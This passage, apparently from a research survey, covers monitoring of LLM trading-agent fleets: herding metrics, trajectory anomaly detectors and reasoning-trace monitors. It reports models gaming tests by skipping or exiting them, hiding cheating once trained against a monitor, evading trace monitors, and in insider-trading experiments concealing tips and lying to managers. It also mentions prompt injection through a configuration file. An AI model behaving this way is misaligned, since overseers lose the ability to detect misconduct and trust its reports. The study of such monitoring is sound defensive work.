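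The researchers also counted 3,878 sell cascades, defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The total is hard to interpret because the definition doesn't account for how busy the market was. The fleet carried out about 300,000 blockchain actions in 21 days, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so ten sales in ten minutes may not have been unusual at busy times.

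Portfolios also became more alike during the event. The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens both vaults in a pair hold divided by the number at least one of them holds. If one vault holds tokens A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The average across pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of this increase may have occurred simply because the market's eliminations left fewer tokens to choose from.

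Barton and colleagues point out that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. This shows some disagreement between agents, but a period with 99 purchases and one sale would also count.

### Measuring herding

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, introduced a measure of herding that allows for the number of traders:

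H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of traders who increased their holdings of an asset during a period, and S is the number who reduced them. The expected share of buyers, p, is the average across all assets in that period. The adjustment factor, AF, is the average gap between B / (B + S) and p that chance alone would produce.

Suppose that purchases and sales are equally common across all tokens, so p is 0.5.

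| Agents that bought the token | Gap from p | AF | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

H is higher when 80 out of 100 agents buy than when eight out of ten do, because chance is much less likely to produce the larger group's result. This makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. Frey, Herbst and Walter (2014), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, show that H is a valid test of whether herding exists but understates its extent when few traders are active. If every agent has an 80% chance of buying, H will average about 0.18 with ten agents and 0.26 with 100. A fleet with few active agents can therefore seem to herd less than one with many, even when it herds just as much.

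Lakonishok and colleagues found an average H of only 0.027 among 341 managers of US pension funds from 1985 to 1989. With p at 0.5, that means about 52.7% of managers traded an average stock in one direction and 47.3% in the other. Their data were quarterly, so agents that trade every few minutes would need a separate benchmark.

H can also miss a general panic. If 90% of the agents trading each token are selling, p falls to 10% but H stays near or below zero, because no token stands out. An operator should therefore also track p. A high H is not necessarily a problem, since traders who all respond promptly to the same genuine news help prices adjust. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the measure to live trading by agents.

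### Conflicting laboratory evidence

Some experiments suggest that LLM agents herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used LLM agents to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Each trader saw the earlier trades and received a private signal about an asset's value that was right 70% of the time. Herding meant ignoring the signal to follow the majority. In one version, prices responded slowly to trades, so herding was sometimes the most profitable choice.

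| Decision | Human professionals | LLM agents | LLM agents guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The remaining decisions included trading against the majority and not trading. The LLM agents avoided herding mainly because they ignored the other trades. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. An agent with a negative signal valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell, but accounting for the earlier trades would have raised its estimate to 83. Guidance to maximise profit changed this behaviour, so a prompt that seems harmless could have a large effect on herding.

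*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even agents given a tendency to herd did not reliably switch to the majority's trading style. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had identical LLM agents decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. When the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, the agents formed different expectations about each other, and only some withdrew.

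Other studies found that agents behaved more alike. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the agents' final portfolio values were closer together than those of human traders. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which similar prompts led to correlated trades, and an experiment in which models largely copied analysts' ratings, even fake ones.

Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish imitation from similar reactions to the same information. The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment received different private signals and nearly always followed them. If they had all received the same signal, they would have made almost the same trade without imitating each other. DX Terminal Pro's agents shared their market data, so the low rate of herding in the laboratory is weak evidence of whether agents in a live fleet will make similar trades at the same time. However,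 the fund experiment shows that agents with the same information can still disagree.

### Failures that appear only in the population

A population of agents can also fail even when every agent passes its own check. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 credit agents that assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had shorter credit histories, so the agents' estimates for it were less certain. Each agent lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty, then gave equal treatment to applicants who had the same adjusted score.

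In the simulation, every agent passed the fairness check on every decision. But as they all grew more cautious in response to shared losses, the gap between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. Comparing the agents with each other would not have revealed this, since they were all changing in the same way. The simulation was designed to make the agents more cautious, so it shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is.

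De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring the population's mix of decisions by comparing it with an expected mix set in advance. Their index is 1 when the two match and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, if an operator expects a trading fleet's decisions to be 10% purchases, 10% sales and 80% neither, but the actual shares are 45%, 5% and 50%, the index is 0.88.

In a second simulation, this index raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions became too common. A monitor that counted only the prohibited actions gave 12 steps' warning. Harmless behaviour changed first by design, which favoured the index. The index would miss a harm that left the overall mix of actions unchanged, such as the wrong agents buying while total purchases stayed the same. For a fleet of trading agents, the expected mix would also have to account for the news.

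One operator's logs cannot show what other firms' agents are doing. In Kohli's simulations of automated wealth management, market-wide selling came mainly from rules that cut risk when volatility or losses rose. An index based on the agents' combined trading, public returns and the agents' estimated effect on prices predicted severe sell-offs moderately well. It explained 56% of the variation in simulated economies held back for testing, while the concentration of model providers explained none. To calculate the index for a real market, a supervisor would need trading totals from every firm, and Kohli proposes a way to add them up without revealing individual clients' trades.

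## Detecting unusual sequences of tool calls and steps

An agent's trades can look normal even when it skipped an important step. Suppose a firm asks an agent to buy Nvidia shares. The agent usually reads the news, gets the price, checks the order against the firm's risk limits, places the order and reports back. One day it gets the price and places the order without checking the risk limits. The order is an ordinary size, so comparing it with the agent's past trades or with its peers' trades would show nothing unusual.

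If the firm knows the risk check is compulsory, it only needs a rule confirming that the check took place. Dubey combined such a rule, which listed the calls each task required, with the software that recalculated agents' totals. This raised the share of failures detected from 60% to 96%, still with no false alarms. Dubey designed the checks after inspecting failures in the same runs, but they also caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs. Detectors that learn from past runs are more useful for steps that nobody thought to make compulsory.

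### Turning a run into data

A detector can treat a run as a sequence, a graph or a row of features.

| Representation | The run with the skipped check | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | News, price, order, report | Which earlier step each step relied on |
| Graph | A link from "price" to "order" that normal runs lack | Detail within each step |
| Features | Four tool calls instead of five | The order of the calls |

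Wang and colleagues note that graphs show the connections between steps explicitly but often leave details, such as a tool's inputs, less organised. A row of features is the easiest to score, because the methods for trades also work on it, but it can miss a fault entirely. If the agent had checked the risk limits just after placing the order, the run would have had the usual five calls, and every count would have been normal.

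Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested the feature approach on a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools. They looked for silent failures, which produce no error message. They reduced each run to 16 features, including the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text the models processed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learns from labelled examples, was 98% accurate. SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs and needs no faulty examples, was 96% accurate.

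The labels make these figures less impressive. Experts defined one expected path for each request, and any run that used the same agent or tool twice counted as anomalous. An assistant that looked up two share prices to compare two companies would break that rule. The numbers of tools and steps were among the most informative features, so the detectors may have learned mostly to count calls. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short and to leave the expected path without a loop or an error, much like the run with the skipped risk check.

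### Learning which steps can change places

Sequence rules work poorly when an agent has many legitimate routes to a goal. An agent that must look up five independent facts before trading can do so in 120 orders, and a detector that accepted only familiar sequences would flag most of them at first. In Khatchadourian's tests, repeated runs of the same case often reached the same decision through different steps. Ignoring the order of calls would solve this problem, but the detector would then miss a risk check made after the trade.

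*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that learns which parts of the order of tool calls matter. The system needs only a gateway's record of the calls, including their inputs, outputs and order, and not the agent's prompts or reasoning. An algorithm uses past normal runs to assign each tool to a level. Tools that the agent uses in either order share a level, and a tool may lead only to tools on the next level.

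In the trading example, reading the news and getting the price would both be on level 1 if the agent sometimes did one first and sometimes the other. The risk check would be on level 2 and placing the order on level 3. A run that went straight from getting the price to placing the order would skip level 2, so TraceAegis would flag it.

TraceAegis then splits each run into short units, such as "price, risk check, order", and a language model summarises similar units as rules with conditions. One rule might require the risk check to cover the same shares and amount as the order. TraceAegis first checks the sequence of steps in a new run, and examines the conditions only if the run passes. The conditions could catch an agent that checked the limits for 100 shares and then bought 1,000.

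Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchasing. Each agent had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and the rest followed a familiar path with inconsistent content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 97% for the clinic and 93% for purchasing, compared with 85% and 84% for DeepSeek-V3 on its own. Without the levels, the clinic score fell to 76% because the language model made errors such as merging the rules for three departments and leaving one of them out.

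TraceAegis also reports a test during a security exercise at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack hid instructions in a configuration file and made the agent write its report before it had verified the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the agent's path. This test is better evidence than a simulation because the agent was in real use, but the attacks were deliberate, and the detection rate does not measure how many ordinary runs the system would flag.

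TraceAegis also depends heavily on a clean history. It places each tool on the earliest level that past runs support, and it never discards a relationship it has learned. A single past run that skipped the risk check could therefore make later skips look normal.

### Comparing the steps with the task

A detector can also allow for many legitimate routes by judging the steps against the task. Two price lookups are odd if the task is to buy one company's shares, but ordinary if it is to compare two companies. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network that takes both the task and the steps as input.

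The network is a Siamese recurrent autoencoder. It is Siamese because it has two branches and compares their outputs. One branch converts an embedding of the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other is recurrent, so it reads the embeddings of the steps one at a time, and it compresses them into a second list of 128 numbers. The network is an autoencoder because it then tries to reconstruct the steps it compressed.

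Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

L_match = max(0, d(task, own steps) − d(task, other steps) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two lists, and "other steps" come from a different task. If the right steps for "buy Nvidia shares" are at a distance of 0.4 from the task, and the steps for an unrelated task are at 1.1, the matching loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1, or 0.3. Training pushes the unrelated steps away until they are at least 1 further from the task than the right steps. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original steps and the reconstructed ones. It is high when a sequence is unlike those in the training data.

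Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal runs. GPT-5 created the test anomalies by inserting one to three inappropriate steps into other runs. F1 was 88% on business tasks written as plain commands and 94% on structured tool calls. On a separate validation set, F1 was 82% with the matching loss alone, 75% with the reconstruction loss alone, and 92% with both. A simpler detector that averaged the embeddings of all the steps and applied an isolation forest reached only 53% in the main test, because averaging dilutes a single odd step. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 96% on runs of two to five steps to 87% on runs of more than ten, because 128 numbers can hold only limited detail.

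The skipped risk check would be a difficult case for this design. The task "buy Nvidia shares" does not mention a risk check, so a run without one could still match the task, and detection would depend on the reconstruction. Advani's tests give little evidence that this would work, because the artificial faults added steps rather than removing them.

### Locating the faulty step

Trajectory Guard gives one verdict on a whole run, but a reviewer of a 50-step run also needs to know which step to check. TrajAD, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained on their TrajBench dataset, also gives the number of the first faulty step. Its input is the instructions and every thought, action and result. About a third of TrajBench's artificial faults make the task fail, about a third add unnecessary steps, and the rest make the agent continue when the task is impossible or already finished.

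TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with extra trained parameters equal to about 1.8% of the total.

| Model | F1 | Faults located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

A model counted as locating a fault only if it named the right step and described the error in terms that resembled the true description. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the error. The researchers had tended to place faults in the middle of runs, which probably made the step easier to guess.

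A version of TrajAD trained without any examples from simulated physical tasks had an F1 of 83.1% for detecting faults in those tasks, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version trained with such examples. However, it located only 38.3% of faults, compared with 52.5% for the other version. If a trading firm used TrajAD without retraining it, the model might therefore detect faults better than it located them.

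Knowing the faulty step would let an agent retry from the step before it, without restarting the whole task. Dubey tested a similar repair, using software checks to find failures. Retrying from an earlier step fixed 16% of the failed runs, and also telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. A trading agent cannot undo a filled order, so TrajAD would have to examine the run before the order reached the broker.

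### Monitoring a team of agents

Some trading desks use separate agents to, for example, read the news, check risk and place orders. A fault in one agent can then show up in another's behaviour. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that monitors all the agents together.

LumiMAS logs when each agent starts and finishes, along with every model call and tool use. An autoencoder trained on normal runs reconstructs measurements for each agent, such as running time, text processed and tools used. A second autoencoder reconstructs embeddings of the agents' text. A combined detector reconstructs the compressed versions from both. In each case, a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. When LumiMAS flags a run, one language model classifies the fault, and another searches the log for the agent that introduced it.

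Solomon and colleagues tested seven applications, with more than 2,000 normal runs of each. Every test set had 200 runs, half of them faulty. The table shows F1 for five kinds of fault. A direct prompt injection places malicious instructions in the user's input, and an indirect one places them in material the agent retrieves.

| Fault | Measurements | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 72.2% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
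| Bias | 60.5% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Direct prompt injection | 73.4% | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.4% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 62.6% | 71.4% | 53.6% |

The indirect attack lured agents into following one deceptive web link after another, so it probably stood out in their running times. Poisoned memory is the closest of the five to the false Nvidia belief, which changed what the agent read without making it do more work. The combined detector flagged 61% of the poisoned runs but also 65% of the normal ones, so it would have been useless for this fault. The text detector did better, flagging 71% of the poisoned runs and 28% of the normal ones.

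The combined detector raised false alarms on an average of 26.7% of normal runs across all the tests. The language model that labels the fault can also dismiss alerts, which removed about 60% of the false alarms. The model was less reliable at telling faults apart and often mislabelled attacks as hallucinations.

Replacing one of an agent's tools requires retraining the detector, while rewording a task usually does not. Retraining takes about five minutes on a GPU, but collecting enough new normal runs could take much longer.

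### Finding loops

A loop detector needs no examples of normal behaviour, because it checks for repetition within a single run. But repetition is often useful, so the detector has to distinguish a trading agent that checks ten prices in turn from one that wastes time and money by requesting the same price repeatedly.

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bad loops from other repetition by checking both the calls and their outputs. The method puts a run's calls in time order and searches for groups of three or more consecutive calls that recur unusually often. If it finds one, it compares embeddings of the outputs of related steps, and classifies repeated calls with very similar outputs as a bad loop.

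They tested the method on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, of which 57 contained bad loops.

| Evidence of a loop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 30% | 88% |
| Similar outputs | 16% | 91% |
| Both | 62% | 86% |

Financial data caused many of the false alarms when the method relied on outputs alone. Daily prices for two companies can have very similar embeddings even when the prices differ a lot, so an agent that downloaded both seemed to be repeating itself. Comparing the numbers directly would help. The reported results use the thresholds that worked best on these 1,575 runs, so performance on new runs could be lower.

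### Speed, training data and location

| Detector | Training data | Speed | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal tool-call logs | Depends on the language model | The broken order or condition |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 normal runs | 32 ms on a graphics processor, 161 ms on an ordinary one | Nothing within the run |
| TrajAD | About 57,000 runs, half of them faulty | Requires a 4-billion-parameter language model | The first faulty step |
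| LumiMAS | Normal runs of the same application | 57 ms, plus language models for explanations | The agent responsible |
| Loop detector | None, but someone must set thresholds | Quick search, then embeddings for suspected loops | The repeated calls |

The quickest hosted language model in Advani's comparison took 557 ms, 17 times as long as Trajectory Guard. That would still be fast enough for an agent that trades every few minutes, but using the model on every run of a large fleet would be expensive. As with replay, an operator could reserve TrajAD and LumiMAS's explanations for runs that a faster detector has already flagged.

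Few detectors can both work during a run and locate the fault. Wang and colleagues compare nine studies of anomaly detection, and four describe methods that can work while the agent is still running. Only three, including LumiMAS, can identify a particular agent or action.

### Injected faults and real failures

Most of the results above come from faults that researchers created, and real faults may occur at different points in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 real failures of multi-agent systems, annotated with help from AI tools. The faults usually entered early, mostly as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. TrajBench's faults are weighted toward the middle of runs by design, so TrajAD had fewer early faults to train on.

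Real failures can also leave fewer signs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors on 660 runs of customer-service agents that had failed or succeeded without interference. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing. An agent that stops early need not repeat anything, so a loop detector has little to find. They measured the chance that a detector would score a failed run higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Counting the steps reached 72%, compared with 67% for their version of the loop detector and 62% for a detector that looked for rare links in a graph.

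The best detector in that comparison scored 79%. It measured how far the model's internal activity was from its activity in successful runs, which requires access to the model's internals that most hosted models don't provide. Even with that access, if the detector raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its alerts would be correct when 5% of runs fail, and only 6% when 1% fail.

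Dubey compared injected and natural failures more directly. The main statistical detector caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, depending on the dataset. Of the 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed naturally, and the detectors scored those failures the same as healthy runs or lower. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Seven of the 11 ended without an answer, and a five-line program that checked for a proper final step caught all seven with no false alarms.

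Trajectory Guard's results on outside data look better, but they do not show whether it could tell good runs from bad ones, because neither outside collection included normal runs. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logged failures of multi-agent systems. Two of the language models in the same comparison flagged all 184 failures, but a program that flagged every run would do the same.

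Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that recall alone can be misleading. He inserted faults that changed an agent's steps but not its final reply, then showed a language model only the user's request and the reply. The model couldn't see the faults, but it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the original, correct runs equally often because their requests and replies were identical. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on their faulty copies, which gives zero here.

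Tests of fault location also need a comparison with a simple rule. On three groups of runs in Naagarajan and Streif's study, a rule that always chose the last step as the faulty one matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent merely gave up, the labels marked the point where it stopped, usually at or near the end. In the largest group of failures that they checked by replay, only 66 of 596 had a step that made success impossible, so the rest had no single faulty step for a detector to find.

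## Detecting anomalies in reasoning traces

An agent's orders and tool calls show what it did, and its reasoning trace may also show why. A detector can check whether a trace is unusual for that agent, whether it contains an intention that the operator forbids, and whether it matches the agent's inputs and actions. Each check needs its own method, and a trace can pass one and fail another.

### One trade and three checks

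Suppose an agent manages a portfolio under a rule against trading on non-public information. At 9:50 it reads a message from a supplier of Norvane, an invented food company. According to the message, a rival will announce a takeover of Norvane the next day. At 10:15 the agent buys 500 Norvane shares. Its trace reads: "The takeover is not public yet. Buy 500 shares before the announcement. In the rationale, cite rising volume." The rationale it gives the firm is "Trading volume has doubled since Monday, and the position stays below the 5% limit."

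To check whether the text is unusual, a detector can convert the trace into an embedding and measure how far it lies from those of the agent's earlier traces. A common measure is cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

a and b are the two lists of numbers, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. For (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 1 − 0.96, or 0.04. Real embeddings have many more entries, but the calculation is the same.

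Suppose the detector averages the distance to the ten nearest earlier traces, and 99% of past traces scored below 0.20. The Norvane trace might score 0.16 and raise no alert, because the agent often writes about takeovers, announcements and volume. The agent's first trace about government bonds might score 0.35 and raise an alert, even if its user had just told it to buy them.

Scoring each sentence separately could help because the plan to cite a different reason takes up only one sentence. However, it would also produce more false alarms, and the related text detector in LumiMAS already flagged more than a quarter of normal runs. Text distance is probably more useful for finding traces that have become garbled or changed style after a model update.

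An LLM monitor can look for forbidden intentions directly. The operator writes criteria, and the monitor returns a verdict on each. The Norvane trace would meet two criteria that an operator is likely to include: using information that the agent believes is non-public, and planning to give a false reason for a trade. If the monitor has to quote the sentence behind each verdict, ordinary software can check that the sentence appears in the trace.

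A consistency check splits the trace and the rationale into claims and compares each with the log. A language model may have to extract the claims, but ordinary software can check most of the numbers.

| Claim or intention | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover is not public | No report in the news feed; one private message at 9:50 | Consistent |
| Buy 500 shares | Order for 500 shares | Consistent |
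| Volume has doubled since Monday | Market data show a 4% rise | False |
| The position stays below 5% | Broker's records show 3% after the purchase | Consistent |
| Rising volume is the reason for the trade | The trace gives the takeover as the reason | Contradictory |

If the agent had written only the rationale in its trace, the LLM monitor would have found no forbidden intention, but the consistency check would still have caught the false volume figure. If volume really had doubled as well, all three checks would have passed. Whatever the trace contained, the operator could still replay the decision with and without the 9:50 message to see whether the message affected it.

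Few researchers have tested consistency checks on trading agents. Among studies of how these agents form their views, Ren and colleagues found only two that test whether an answer is based on the evidence retrieved for it: FinGround and Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*.

### OpenAI's test of an LLM monitor

The best-known test of reading traces for bad intentions is reported in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored a frontier model while it trained on coding tasks. The model had to make a set of automatic tests pass, and it sometimes did so without solving the task. Two tricks spread to nearly all the training tasks: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the testing software skip tests.

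The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for cheating. One version received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and the other also received the agent's reasoning. Both tricks leave a recognisable phrase in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and measure the monitors' recall.

| Monitor | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both tricks | Precision |
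|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors checked for any kind of cheating, while the text search covered only these two kinds.

Reading the reasoning helped so much partly because the model often stated its plans explicitly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the model often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack".

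Once someone knows about a trick like these, a text search can find it without a language model. The monitor's advantage is that it can find tricks nobody has listed. It flagged the test-skipping trick before the researchers noticed it and also caught rarer tricks that worked on only one task. Its recall on the rarer tricks is unknown because nobody had a complete list of them.

### Using the monitor's verdict in training

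Baker and colleagues then tested whether penalising bad intentions in the trace would stop the cheating. They used a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although its prompt told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. In this experiment, the monitor saw only the reasoning.

With ordinary training, the model cheated more and more but continued to reveal this in its reasoning trace. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second copy of the model received a reward only when it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In one example, the model discussed several possible causes of a bug in its trace, then removed the failing check.

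The important change is that the trace no longer helped detection. A monitor with access to the code as well would probably have caught such an obvious edit, so an operator with a full log should expect better than near-zero recall.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, discarding each flagged solution and asking for another, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the openly cheating model often ran out of attempts without producing one that the monitor accepted. The model trained against the monitor could always produce an accepted solution, but many of the accepted solutions were cheats. A trading operator who blocks flagged orders and asks the agent to retry could face the same problem if earlier training had taught the agent to avoid being flagged.

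OpenAI advises developers not to apply strong training pressure to the content of reasoning traces. Some trading models already learn under related pressure. Ren and colleagues describe Trading-R1, which trains a model to write structured investment theses and turn them into trades. They conclude that the reward shapes the traces of such models, so a trace does not record how the model reached its decision.

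Weaker pressure may also matter. If a firm fixes only the faults its monitor flags, it may gradually select for faults the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility for their own training runs but found no evidence of it.

### How readable traces remain

Research from 2026 suggests that monitoring traces still works but is becoming harder on some of the newest models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites tests in which most frontier models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". It also cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without written reasoning.

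OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information when it misbehaves, according to a passage from the model's technical report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The text can still be perfectly readable. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its trace, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

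OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and therefore suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for trading, because choosing whether to buy, sell or wait may need very little reasoning. An agent could leave its real reason out of the trace and still make the same choice.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment. If the flags depended partly on reasoning traces, some of the difference could instead come from Astra's traces revealing less than Sol's.

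Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found similar concerns at other developers. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its traces remained legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its trace slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt.

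Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must hold for trace monitoring to be useful. The table adds an example of how each could fail for a trading agent.

| Condition | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The model needs the trace for complex reasoning | The agent chooses to buy without writing down anything relevant |
| People can read the trace | The text drifts into private shorthand |
| The trace reflects the actual reasoning | The agent cites rising volume but bought because of a tip |
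| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor reads about the tip but doesn't recognise it as inside information |
| Traces add something to watching actions | Every flagged order had already broken a limit that software checks |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published evidence on some of these conditions, but none covers them all, and their tests differ too much to compare closely. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers let qualified outsiders see raw traces. Developers may be reluctant because competitors could train their own models on the traces. A trading firm that uses a hosted model may therefore have only another model's summary of the reasoning in its log, and its monitor would have to judge that summary instead of the raw trace.

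### The insider-trading experiment

An early experiment with GPT-4 shows why a monitor should read more than the rationale. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a trading agent at a fictional firm, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 acted on the tip more often than not, and its reports to its manager usually concealed why it had bought the shares. Even the strongest instruction against illegal trading didn't stop the trades completely.

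GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment with other models. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a run with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In its private reasoning, the model recommended buying before the news broke while minimising the risk of detection. It planned to leave the tip out of its report and present the trade as the result of additional analysis. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance, it replied that it had been lucky. An LLM monitor would probably have flagged the private reasoning easily, though one run can't show how often a model would reason this openly.

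Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked the newer Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B whether they had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured each model's preference for the false answer from the probabilities it gave to each reply. The preference was stronger when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

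The effect was much larger for positively worded questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for negatively worded ones (8 and 1). A compliance team that words its questions in only one way could therefore misjudge an agent's honesty.

Shkolnikov argues that the original experiment does not show a model developing its own aim to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role, the pressure and the goal. In the new tests, telling the model to attribute the trade to public analysis, rather than only giving it a motive to hide the tip, increased concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An operator has to catch the false report whether the idea came from the prompt or the model, but needs the full prompt in the log to tell which.

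Another of Shkolnikov's tests suggests that asking an agent afterwards why it traded is unreliable. The models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked what they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten options, because they had not recorded a choice anywhere. When the prompt had assigned the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. An agent's later explanation of a trade may also be made up in response to the question. The trace it wrote before the order is better evidence, though it is still the agent's own account.

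### Whether a trace shows the real cause

Even a reasoning trace written before an agent places a trading order may not describe what caused the order. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification, or writing may help it calculate even if the words don't describe the calculation. Ren and colleagues report that in one test of Alpha Arena's live trading contest, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

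*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut et al., 2025) compares models' explanations with the measured effects of their inputs. Four small open models estimated the probability of company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance workers' licences. The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction by replacing inputs with typical values in different combinations. They classified each of 47 numerical inputs as having a positive, negative or neutral effect. Separately, they asked each model which effect it expected the input to have.

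| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so two of the models did no better than chance without an explanation, and one did no better even with one. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models relied on associations with the inputs' names, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than on how they used the numbers.

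The study is limited evidence about trading agents' traces because its models were small, their predictions were often only slightly better than chance, and they explained each input in general terms rather than reasoning through a particular case. Its main value here is its method, which an operator can use by changing one input at a time to see whether the decision depends on the inputs the agent cites.

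A similar comparison can cover many decisions at once. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had LLM agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. For markets with two firms, they used another model to list the causes the agents described in their traces, such as a competitor's price affecting their own. Lee and Park then used statistical tests to look for links in the actual data, such as whether one firm's past prices helped predict the other's next price.

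Part of their faithfulness score is the Jaccard similarity of these two sets of links, the measure Barton and colleagues used to compare vaults' holdings. The full score also depends on the direction of each link.

Lee and Park measured collusion by comparing average profit, π, with the profit under normal competition, π_N, and the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly, π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

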